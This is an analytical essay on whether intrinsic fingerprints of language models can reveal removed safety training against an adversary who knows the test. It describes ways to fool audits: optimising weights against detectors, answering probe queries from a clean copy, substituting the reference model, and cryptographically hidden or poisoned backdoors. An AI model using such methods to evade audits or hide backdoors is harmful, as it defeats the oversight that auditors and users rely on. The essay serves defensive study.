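# Can intrinsic model fingerprints survive an adversary who knows how they are measured?

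## What a fingerprint measures and what the adversary wants to hide

A model fingerprint is a measurement of a neural network that helps an examiner decide where the network came from or whether someone has altered it. Most fingerprint research aims to catch stolen copies. A smaller, newer line of research tests whether a publicly downloadable model still has its developer's safety training. Someone who has removed that training wants the fingerprint to match the original model's, whereas a thief wants it to differ. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from these opposing goals.

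### Weights, activations and safety training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and anyone who has one can run the model. Activations are the numbers the units produce while the model processes a particular input. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model again.

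The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build large language models. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model less likely to cause harm. Its most visible effect is refusal, in which the model declines a request for, say, working malware.

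In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for download. Others can then study the model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. They can also remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, notes that versions advertised as uncensored appear within days of a major release. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a count by Sokhansanj of 8,608 safety-modified repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face; modified models complied with 74 to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

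### Hashes, embedded marks and intrinsic fingerprints

Software publishers can prove that a file is the one they released by using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every bit of the file. Changing a single bit produces a different string. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that such an identifier lets a later party establish that the system in front of them is the one an audit examined, though it does not make the system secure. Without a way to establish this, the audit is of little use to them. If a checkpoint's hash equals the one its developer published, the examiner needs no further test to identify it.

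Many checkpoints fail that check for innocent reasons. People quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and they convert files from one format to another. Messenger notes that both of these ordinary operations break the match. Removing the safety training also breaks it. The examiner learns from a mismatched hash only that two files differ, not how they differ.

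An embedded mark is something the owner plants in the model before release and looks for later, such as a pattern in the weights or a secret response to an odd question. It survives some of the changes that break a hash, but it can't help an owner who released the model without one. Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues raised this objection to software watermarks in *Design and Evaluation of Birthmarks for Detecting Theft of Java Programs*, since an owner can't use a watermark to prove anything about a stolen module that nobody marked. The same objection applies to every unmarked model already in circulation.

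An intrinsic fingerprint relies on properties the model already has, so it needs no such preparation. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) writes it as f = F(M), where F is a procedure that extracts a signature from the model M. F may work on the model's weights, its activations, or its answers to a fixed set of questions. "Fingerprint" used to mean only measurements of this kind, but many papers now also use it for planted secrets, which Xu and colleagues call invasive fingerprints.

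Messenger's measurement is a fair example of a fingerprint taken from activations. The examiner gives the model pairs of prompts that resemble each other except in their harmfulness, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. At one layer of the network, the examiner records the activations at the last word-piece of each prompt. Averaging the harmful group, averaging the harmless group and subtracting gives a direction in the space of activations. The score is then

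separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along that direction and σ is their pooled standard deviation. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions mostly scored between about 4 and 8. The idea is that safety training pushes the two groups apart, so that some ways of removing it let them drift together again.

### Definitions from software birthmarks

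Software engineers developed a vocabulary for this kind of measurement two decades ago. Tamada and colleagues wanted to recognise stolen Java code without having its source. They start from a copy relation, a rule supplied by the user for when program q counts as a copy of program p. The rule might cover only exact duplicates, or also duplicates with every identifier renamed. It has to be an equivalence relation, so if q is a copy of p then p is a copy of q, and a copy of a copy is also a copy. A software birthmark is a set of characteristics f(p) that meets two conditions.

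1. f(p) comes from p alone, without any extra information.
2. If q is a copy of p, then f(p) = f(q).

Condition 2 guarantees that programs with different birthmarks are not copies, but equal birthmarks only raise a suspicion of copying. One birthmark that Tamada and colleagues proposed is an alphabetical list of the well-known library classes a program uses. A copier cannot easily change this list without rewriting the parts of the program that depend on those classes.

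A birthmark that gave the same value for every program would meet both conditions and be useless. Tamada and colleagues therefore added two further properties that a birthmark should have, which *k-gram Based Software Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2005) restated as credibility and resilience. Credibility means that if two people write p and q independently, then f(p) ≠ f(q), even when the programs do the same job. For example, a credible birthmark distinguishes a recursive factorial program from an iterative one, although both produce the same outputs. Resilience means that if p′ is the result of applying a set T of behaviour-preserving transformations to p, then f(p) = f(p′).

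Stating T makes resilience testable, because an experimenter can apply the listed transformations and compare the birthmarks before and after. It also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover transformations outside T. Tamada and colleagues had asked for tolerance of any transformation, and conceded that such a strong birthmark would be hard to find. Credibility and resilience trade off against each other. When Myles and Collberg lengthened the instruction sequences in their birthmark, credibility improved but resilience fell.

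In practice, researchers compute a similarity score and choose a threshold rather than require fingerprints to be equal. They often summarise the score's performance by its AUROC. For a test of tampering, the AUROC is the probability that a random altered model scores above a random unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

All of this carries over to models. Just as f(p) is computed from p alone, a model's fingerprint is computed from the checkpoint alone, with no planted secret. *IPGuard* (2019), an early fingerprinting method for classifiers, uses the terms uniqueness and robustness for credibility and resilience, while Xu and colleagues use reliability and robustness. A credible fingerprint does not match two separately trained models, however similar their knowledge or outputs. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) provides a demanding case. It uses the weights alone to compute the distance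 between models as an angle, which is 0 for identical models and close to 1.57, a right angle, for unrelated ones. Two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model with public intermediate checkpoints, started at distance 0 and ended 1.55 apart, even though they trained on nearly identical text.

Resilience is harder to apply to models. A few transformations leave all of a model's outputs unchanged. One is reordering the units in a layer along with their connections, which resembles the work of an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites a program so that it is hard to read but behaves as before. But most changes people make to models alter the outputs, which is the purpose of fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, told its annotators to count a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged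 them, but not if the two models only shared an architecture or code. Under the copy relation of Tamada and colleagues, a copy must behave like its original, so most derived models would not be copies.

Birthmark research has moved in the same direction. In *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, including Tamada (2026), extend resilience to code that someone has reused, added to and partly rewritten. They argue that copying in practice looks like this. T therefore has to include some changes of behaviour for models too, and someone has to decide which ones.

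### Why a thief and a safety-remover want opposite results

A lineage test checks whether one model derives from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) does this by comparing the suspect's outputs with those of the possible parent, using unrelated models to establish how much similarity arises anyway. The test is usually needed in a dispute over ownership. In a case that Xu and colleagues present as representative, the team behind Llama3-V derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, released it in 2024 without proper credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. Someone determined to keep such a model in circulation will modify its weights until the fingerprint stops matching, so the examiner needs a fingerprint that survives whatever they do.

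Another adversary might strip the safety training from a well-known model and upload the result under the original name. They want the fingerprint to match so that the checkpoint passes as the clean model, and they have no interest in hiding its parentage. The examiner needs a safety-removal test, which checks whether a checkpoint has lost the safety training of the model it came from. The fingerprint used in this test must have tamper sensitivity, meaning that it changes measurably when the safety training is removed.

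Let M be the clean model and r a modification that removes its safety training. In Myles and Collberg's notation, if a fingerprint f is resilient to a set of transformations T that includes r, then f(r(M)) = f(M), so comparing fingerprints cannot distinguish the modified model from the clean one. A fingerprint that no fine-tuning could change would be ideal for detecting stolen models but useless for detecting the removal of safety training. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues for intrinsic methods because they rely on properties that arise from architecture and training and are very hard to erase through continued training. This is a reason to trust them to identify a model's parentage but, if anything, a reason to be wary of using them to detect missing safety training.

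A safety audit needs a fingerprint f that is resilient to a set T of harmless changes and sensitive to a different set, R, of removals. This is logically possible as long as T and R do not overlap. If f also ignores the changes in T when someone applies them to a model M already stripped by a removal r, then quantizing the stripped checkpoint will not help its uploader hide the removal, because f(t(r(M))) = f(r(M)) ≠ f(M) for any t in T. It is difficult in practice because the fingerprint has to respond to the kind of change and disregard its size.

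How far a model's weights have moved is a very poor guide to whether it has been retrained. In Ritch's tests on small models, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model a distance of only 0.0176, while 8-bit quantization moved it 0.020 and 4-bit quantization moved it 0.258, almost 15 times as far as the fine-tuning. This doesn't matter for tracing lineage, which is what Ritch built the distance for. But an auditor who used it to detect retraining, with a threshold of, say, 0.1, would flag the 4-bit model and miss the fine-tuned one. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuned model would also flag both quantized ones.

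Work on integrity checking has always wanted sensitivity, though usually to a wider range of changes than an auditor of safety training cares about. In *VerIDeep* (2018) a fingerprint must be sensitive to any modification of the model's parameters. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, give a more exact definition for tests that see only a model's predicted labels. They define the tampering sensitivity of a test input x as

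s(x) = Pr[ŷ′(x) ≠ ŷ(x)],

where ŷ(x) is the label from the original model and ŷ′(x) the label from a modified model drawn at random from a specified distribution. An input may change its label under one modification and keep it under another, so the number means little until one knows the distribution.

Hoque and colleagues' experiments used a distribution of six families of modification, including planted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), flipped bits, retraining of the last layer and quantization. A customer who has paid a company to serve one exact model may well regard quantization as tampering, but a platform checking uploads for missing safety training does not, and a fingerprint tuned to that distribution could give the platform many false alarms. Like "resilient", "sensitive to tampering" is therefore an inadequate description unless the examiner specifies which modifications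 count as tampering.

A single measurement can sometimes both establish a model's lineage and reveal tampering. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) extracts a refusal vector, a direction much like Messenger's but averaged over the middle layers. It compares two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Quantized models scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their parents, and fine-tuned models scored 0.68 to 0.93. Two models with broken safety training fell to about 0.5, while independently trained models stayed below 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.2, the test classes even the tampered models as relatives. Within a known family, a fall towards 0.5 is a sign of tampering.

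The gap between those bands is narrower than it looks, because merged models scored as low as 0.67, and two tampered models are very few for setting a threshold. A pruned Llama model (pruning compresses a model by deleting weights) scored only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same parent. That score is not exactly comparable with the others because it was not measured against the parent itself. Still, it suggests that drastic compression can lower refusal similarity, as an attack on refusal can.

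### Finding the parent before looking for damage

A safety-removal test usually compares the checkpoint with a reference. Messenger built one version that doesn't need a reference and checks only whether the separation between harmful and harmless prompts exceeds a fixed threshold of 3.5 standard deviations. This is useful when the examiner doesn't know what the checkpoint is. However, some edits rotate the direction while leaving the two groups as far apart as before. To detect those edits, the examiner needs to compare the checkpoint with a stored measurement of the clean model, as Messenger's other version does. Hurtado also scores each checkpoint relative to a reference model that is supposedly unaltered.

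So the examiner has to know the parent, and the label may be wrong. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, but the entry is optional and nobody verifies it. Errors can happen by accident, as when an uploader forgets the entry or a third party re-uploads the file. Ritch found a likely error in a research benchmark, whose notes list Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's own page names another parent. The distance between the two models was 1.567, about as far apart as two models can be. An examiner who compared that pair to look for missing safety training would have found large differences, but they would not have shown whether any was missing.

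The two tests therefore often have to run in order. A lineage test picks the parent out of a set of candidates, and a safety-removal test then compares the checkpoint with that parent. The tests can use different fingerprints, and perhaps should, because the lineage test has to tolerate the damage that the safety-removal test has to detect. Fedorov and colleagues describe a similar routine for software, in which an analyst first retrieves whole projects that may contain reused code and then verifies individual modules. That analyst looks for similarity in both stages, whereas an auditor of safety training looks for similarity first and then for a difference.

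Tamada and colleagues treat copies as symmetrical, but a fine-tuned model inherits from its parent and not the other way round. Most similarity scores are the same in either order, so they show that two checkpoints are related but not which came first. An examiner who mistakes a child for the parent may use an altered model as the clean reference. Ogawa and colleagues also note that a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them.

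### A ladder of adversaries

How well a fingerprint works depends on what the adversary knows about the test and how much of the test they control. Adversaries have similar access when the weights are open, because anyone can download the model and retrain it.

The lowest level of adversary is someone who doesn't know there is a test. Messenger's list of threats includes a developer who deploys a base model or an uncensored variant by accident, and models that carry the wrong label. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is labeled as an ordinary instruction-following model, but its separation was only 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the 20 harmful prompts Messenger tried. Catching such a model, which nobody was trying to disguise, is worthwhile, but it is almost no evidence of how well the test would work against someone trying to beat it.

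A stronger, adaptive adversary knows which properties the examiner measures and how the score works, and chooses modifications accordingly. Since researchers publish their methods, it would be rash to assume anything weaker. The examiner may still have a private probe set, meaning test inputs the adversary has not seen. Hoque and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the method but not the probe set, and their adversary is a company that hosts someone else's model. Such a company can inspect incoming queries. If it recognises the test queries by their general character, it can answer those from a saved copy of the original model and everything else from the altered one. To prevent this, *VerIDeep* already required test inputs to look natural.

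An uploader cannot use that trick once the examiner has downloaded the checkpoint and runs it privately, but can still train the model against the measurement before uploading it. Hurtado studies this threat as a "white-box owner", someone with full access to the weights who optimises them against the detector.

A better-informed adversary also knows the probes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider who changes a system and tunes the new version to give the old answers to questions a verifier is likely to ask. Even without a leak, the provider may be able to infer those questions from public benchmarks and standard auditing practice. A fingerprint like Ritch's uses no prompts, so keeping probes private does not protect it, and an adversary who knows the method has little left to learn.

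The adversary at the top chooses the reference model. This adversary may know nothing about activations or probes, and needs only an examiner who accepts the uploader's word about which model is the clean original. If the uploader names the stripped checkpoint itself as the original, the comparison shows no change, however sensitive the fingerprint. The examiner can prevent this by using an attested reference, a model whose identity its publisher guarantees, for example with a signed hash. Although a hash cannot recognise altered descendants of a model, it can identify the checkpoint the examiner should compare them with.

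## What theory allows and what it rules out

A fingerprint that gave every model the same value would be perfectly resilient, since no modification could change it, but never credible, since it could not tell models apart. A cryptographic hash has the opposite problem. Independently trained models practically never share one, but a modified copy doesn't match the original either. Any useful fingerprint lies between these extremes. It sorts models into groups and treats all the models in a group as the same, so its designer has to choose which differences to ignore.

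A function-preserving transformation changes a model's weights but none of its outputs. It cannot remove or restore safety training, so it should not affect the result of a lineage test or a safety-removal test. If a fingerprint responds to such transformations, an adversary can change the score without changing the model's outputs.

### One network written several ways

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the results. It passes the sum on if the sum is positive and passes on 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds the two. If the incoming weights are (1, 2) and (3, −1) and the outgoing weights are 2 and 1, the network computes

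f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 1·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂).

A naive fingerprint is the list of all six weights, (1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 1), compared by cosine similarity. Swapping the two hidden units along with their outgoing weights reverses the order of the two terms in the sum, so the function stays the same. But the list becomes (3, −1, 1, 2, 1, 2), and its similarity to the original is only 6/20 = 0.30.

Someone could instead multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10. As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so the two factors cancel. The function again stays the same, but the similarity falls to about 0.61.

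It is better to multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add the results: 2·(1, 2) + 1·(3, −1) = (5, 3). Neither disguise changes this sum. But a network with incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 1) and the same outgoing weights also gives (5, 3), even though it computes a different function.

| Network | Cosine similarity to the original | Product | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
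| Original | 1.00 | (5, 3) | 4 |
| Units swapped | 0.30 | (5, 3) | 4 |
| First unit rescaled | 0.61 | (5, 3) | 4 |
| Different network | 0.71 | (5, 3) | 2 |

The different network is closer to the original than either disguised copy under the naive fingerprint, so any threshold that accepts both copies also accepts the different network. All three networks pass the product test, because the product represents only the function the network would compute without its ReLU rule, 5x₁ + 3x₂, which doesn't depend on where the units switch off.

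An examiner could recover some credibility by keeping the units separate. The original then has the unordered list {(2, 4), (3, −1)}, and the different network has {(4, 2), (1, 1)}. Swapping and rescaling units do not change these lists, and each list determines its network's function because the outgoing weights in this example are all positive.

This gain comes with some loss of resilience. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two further changes that preserve a network's function exactly. One adds a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating the first unit here changes the list to {(1, 2), (1, 2), (3, −1)}, but the product is still (5, 3). The examiner can repair the list by merging units that point in the same direction, but only after learning that units can be duplicated this way.

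An adversary may always have another way to change a network's weights without changing its function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that for some ReLU networks of every architecture, the only such changes are reordering and rescaling. Other networks allow more, and random weights would sometimes produce one of these. Where reordering and rescaling are the only such changes, the weights can often be recovered from the function, up to their order and scale. For those networks, an examiner with enough queries could in principle learn from the answers everything that a fully resilient weight fingerprint could measure.

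### Rewriting a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. Each block has a feed-forward part, much like the small network above, and an attention part, which lets the model use earlier words when processing the current one. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the feed-forward units in each block can be reordered independently of the other blocks. Just 20 units have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Attention is divided into parallel heads, which can also be reordered, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

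Attention also allows a more general version of the rescaling trick. A head multiplies its input by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, then uses the results to score how relevant each word is to another. The scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. In the basic formula, someone can therefore choose any invertible matrix C, replace W_Q by W_Q C and W_K by W_K C⁻ᵀ, and leave the scores alone:

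(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The matrix C does what the factor of 10 did in the small network. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists the same freedom for the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. It also notes that some equivalences depend on the particular weights, and its software does not search for those.

Many models rotate queries and keys according to each word's position in the text, which restricts the choice of C. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies which rotations of the weights are compatible with this position encoding. It also shows that the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word-piece, can be reordered, flipped in sign or multiplied by a constant if later parts of the model are adjusted to match.

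A fingerprint can deal with these changes by measuring quantities they leave alone. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use two such quantities. Suppose an adversary applies C as above and also reorders the embedding coordinates with a permutation matrix P. Then

- W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes P(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Pᵀ, which has the same singular values. These measure how far a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions.
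- W_Qᵀ W_K becomes Cᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn.

Zeng and colleagues instead undo the disguise before comparing the models. They match the embedding columns of the two models to find the most likely reordering and sign flips, reverse those changes, and compare the query and key matrices using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. This can work only if the examiner has correctly guessed what kind of disguise was used.

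Activation measurements have the same problem. At input (1, 1), the rescaling changes the values of the small network's hidden units from 3 and 2 to 30 and 2, but the output stays the same. But some activation measurements are unaffected by particular disguises. For example, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares which groups of neurons are active together, and reordering the neurons does not change this.

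Messenger's separation score is a ratio computed within one model, so reordering the activations, flipping their signs or multiplying all of them by a constant leaves it unchanged. Xu and Sheng's cosine similarity between two models' refusal vectors is easier to disrupt, because reordering one model's coordinates would make the vectors look unrelated. That could help a thief hide a model's origin, but it wouldn't help someone pass off a stripped model as the original.

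Gradients, which a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, are even easier to change. Rescaling the first unit of the small network divides the gradient for its incoming weights by 10 and multiplies the gradient for its outgoing weight by 10. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every training objective. Gradient descent doesn't change the rewritten network. A fingerprint built from gradients, such as Zeng and colleagues' TensorGuard, therefore cannot be resilient to every function-preserving transformation.

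### Counting the numbers in a fingerprint

Even a fingerprint that none of these transformations changed would have another limit. Suppose it consists of m numbers computed from n weights, and the adversary knows how to compute them. Fixing the fingerprint at a chosen value gives m equations in n unknowns. If the numbers vary smoothly with the weights, the solutions typically form a set with n − m dimensions.

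In the small network, n = 6 and m = 2, so fixing the product at (5, 3) leaves four dimensions free. Two of them rescale the two hidden units, which doesn't change the function. The other two do change it, and moving along them produces the different network in the table.

In a large model, the weights far outnumber the values in the fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues note that the query and key matrices hold over 15% of the parameters of Llama2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. That is roughly 1.07 billion weights. The model has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, so keeping every singular value and eigenvalue from every layer would give about 262,000 numbers, or one for every 4,096 weights. The fingerprint keeps only the largest values from the first few layers.

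Roughly 85% of the model's parameters don't affect the fingerprint, so removing the safety training by changing only those would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues chose the query and key matrices partly because they expect these to stay fairly stable when later training mainly changes a model's facts or style. That choice makes sense for tracing lineage, but it makes the fingerprint a poor test of whether safety training has been removed.

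However, the count shows only that many other weight settings share the fingerprint. Most of them may be useless as language models, and some may be the original model rewritten. The adversary needs one that works well and has lost its safety training, and the count doesn't establish whether one exists. For example, a fingerprint could be a single number, the share of all possible harmful requests that a model refuses. Even with m = 1 and n in the billions, the adversary couldn't keep this number high while making the model comply with every request. No examiner can try every request, but the example shows that one well-chosen number could constrain the adversary more than a million irrelevant ones.

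Suitable models may also be hard to find even if many exist. A typical hash, for example, has 256 bits, far fewer than a checkpoint, so many checkpoints must share the same hash. Yet nobody knows how to find two that share a modern hash. The search is hard because even a small change to a checkpoint changes its hash unpredictably, which leaves no trend to follow.

Resilient fingerprints, unlike hashes, are designed to change little when the weights change little. Zhang and colleagues cite Weyl's inequality, under which a change ΔM to a matrix moves each singular value by no more than the largest singular value of ΔM. This helps the fingerprint survive quantization and light fine-tuning. It also means that small adjustments to the weights have small and fairly predictable effects on the score, which should make forgery easier than for a hash. Experiments, such as Hurtado's attempts to train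 a checkpoint to get past an audit, are needed to show how easy forgery is in practice. If the probe set is private, the adversary no longer knows exactly which m numbers to preserve.

### What an ideal obfuscator would erase

With the best possible disguise, a fingerprint could measure only what a program does. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) calls this a virtual black box. Someone holding the obfuscated code should be able to compute efficiently only what they could have computed by running the program on inputs of their choice.

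Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, they constructed a family of programs whose source code an examiner can quickly reconstruct from the code of any efficient program that computes the same function, however scrambled. But someone who can only run the program cannot reconstruct the source code, or even predict one particular bit of it better than by guessing.

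These programs therefore have a birthmark that no obfuscator can remove, since the examiner can reconstruct the source and compare it. Barak and colleagues call the construction somewhat contrived, and it does not imply that ordinary programs or language models have such a birthmark. The reconstruction also works on an independently written program with the same function, so it identifies the function but does not show that the program was copied.

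They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator O achieves it if, for any two programs p and q of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish O(p) from O(q). One extremely slow way to achieve this is to go through all programs of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function as the input program. This turns equivalent programs of the same size into the same program, which removes any trace of who wrote them.

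For almost two decades, nobody could build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator on assumptions that cryptographers trusted, and cryptanalysts broke several of the proposed assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build one for all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that four long-studied problems are hard.

The consequence for birthmarks takes only a few steps. Let p and q be independently written programs of the same size and function, and let b be any birthmark that an examiner can compute efficiently. If b is resilient to O, then

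b(p) = b(O(p)) ≈ b(O(q)) = b(q).

The two equalities follow from resilience. The middle step follows from iO, because if b usually gave different values for O(p) and O(q), computing b would efficiently distinguish them. Since b(p) and b(q) are fixed values, they must match. A birthmark that survives O therefore cannot distinguish a copy of p from an independent program of the same size and function, so it isn't credible in Myles and Collberg's sense.

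The argument adapts a proof by Barak and colleagues, who treat the obfuscator as a "watermark remover". In their version, iO removes any embedded mark that exactly preserves a program's function. They note that the proof fails if the mark can change the program's behaviour slightly.

In principle, all of this applies to neural networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if iO exists for circuits, one can convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate it and convert it back. But iO is still far too inefficient for practical use (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). An obfuscated network would also have an unusual structure, so an examiner expecting an ordinary Llama checkpoint would have good reason to be suspicious.

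A bigger gap between theorem and practice is that the theorem requires p and q to compute the same function. Different sorting routines can easily do this, but two independently trained language models will not agree on every input, because they start from different random weights and usually learn from different data. Each model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of word-pieces, so exact agreement on every prompt would be extremely unlikely. Barak and colleagues stress that iO provides no guarantee for programs that compute different functions.

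Lineage tests can therefore still use a model's answers, as the test by Nikolić and colleagues does. Function-preserving disguises leave those answers unchanged by definition, and the answers can be credible evidence of lineage as long as unrelated models answer differently. Fine-tuning can change them, however, so the test may still fail. The theorem also implies that no weight fingerprint can identify a perfectly disguised model from traces of its history, because whatever survived iO would depend only on the model's function and size.

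For a safety-removal test, the same premise fails for a simpler reason. A stripped model complies with requests that the original refuses, which is why people strip it. An examiner can send both models harmful requests and compare the answers. If the two differ on a share δ of such requests, the chance that k randomly chosen requests all show no difference is (1 − δ)ᵏ. The compliance rates that Messenger cites for modified and original models suggest that δ is at least 0.55. With δ at 0.55 and ten requests, that chance would be about 1 in 3,000.

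Random requests are much less likely to detect a change that affects only a tiny share of inputs. If that share is δ = 10⁻⁹, a million random requests would miss the change 99.9% of the time.

### Changes confined to inputs nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make such a change practically impossible to find by testing. Their method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check with a public key. The modified network checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, a hidden mechanism sets the output. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before.

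This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Without the secret key, even an examiner who has all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the original and modified networks differ. Seeing examples of signed inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

If this idea were applied to safety training, the model would refuse harmful requests from everyone except the holder of the key. Behavioural tests would not reveal this, however many prompts the examiner tried. Inspecting the weights still might, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature-checking mechanism there. The examiner could then find an unexplained component in the network without being able to trigger it.

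Most people who strip safety training have little use for the hidden mechanism. A model advertised as uncensored has to comply with ordinary requests from anyone who downloads it, including the examiner. If the uploader publishes a key to unlock it, the examiner can use the key too. Someone who only wants harmful answers for themselves can run a stripped model privately. The mechanism is more useful to an adversary who hopes another organisation will deploy the model and wants to exploit it there. That threat is serious, but much narrower than the one posed by the thousands of openly modified checkpoints on Hugging Face.

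Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for certain networks, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal algorithm but tampers with its random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

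The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay that way, which is very far from a trained transformer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to deep networks and strengthen it, so that even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal the backdoor. The holder of the secret can alter any input drastically while barely changing the output. Their theorem has conditions of its own:

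- The first layer is a random matrix that training never changes.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Training an ordinary language model adjusts all its weights, including those in the first layer, the word embeddings. The backdoor also has to be in place when the trainer generates the random first layer, so someone who downloads a finished model to remove its fingerprint can't insert it.

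Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to avoid restrictions on architecture, but they assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. This assumption makes the backdoored model hard to pick out. Developers of open-weight models release ordinary weights, so a single obfuscated upload would stand out.

In these theorems, "undetectable" means that an examiner who sees one model, without the clean model the adversary started from, can't reliably tell whether the honest or the dishonest training process produced it. An examiner with an attested reference can compare the weights directly and see that they differ, but must then decide whether the difference comes from innocent fine-tuning or from tampering, which these theorems don't address. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) extend the approach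 to modern image networks, but they conjecture undetectability rather than prove it, and they also assume that the examiner has no clean model.

Hiding a trigger through ordinary fine-tuning gives less protection than the cryptographic constructions do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a model only through training examples labelled by whether the input should set off the bad behaviour. The training process has to learn the rule behind these labels from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too.

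Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the trigger, and having the weights doesn't supply them. An uploader also controls every weight in the checkpoint and could write a mechanism into them directly, a case Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover.

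*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) makes the defender's task easier by supplying the suspicious input. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or an altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The altered function can differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. One strategy is to predict the correct output from the function's outputs on other inputs, then check whether the actual output matches. This works best when ε is small, because almost all the other outputs are then unaltered.

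With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always succeeds if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d measures how complicated the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, the defender can still succeed for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but not for general programs of reasonable size if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists.

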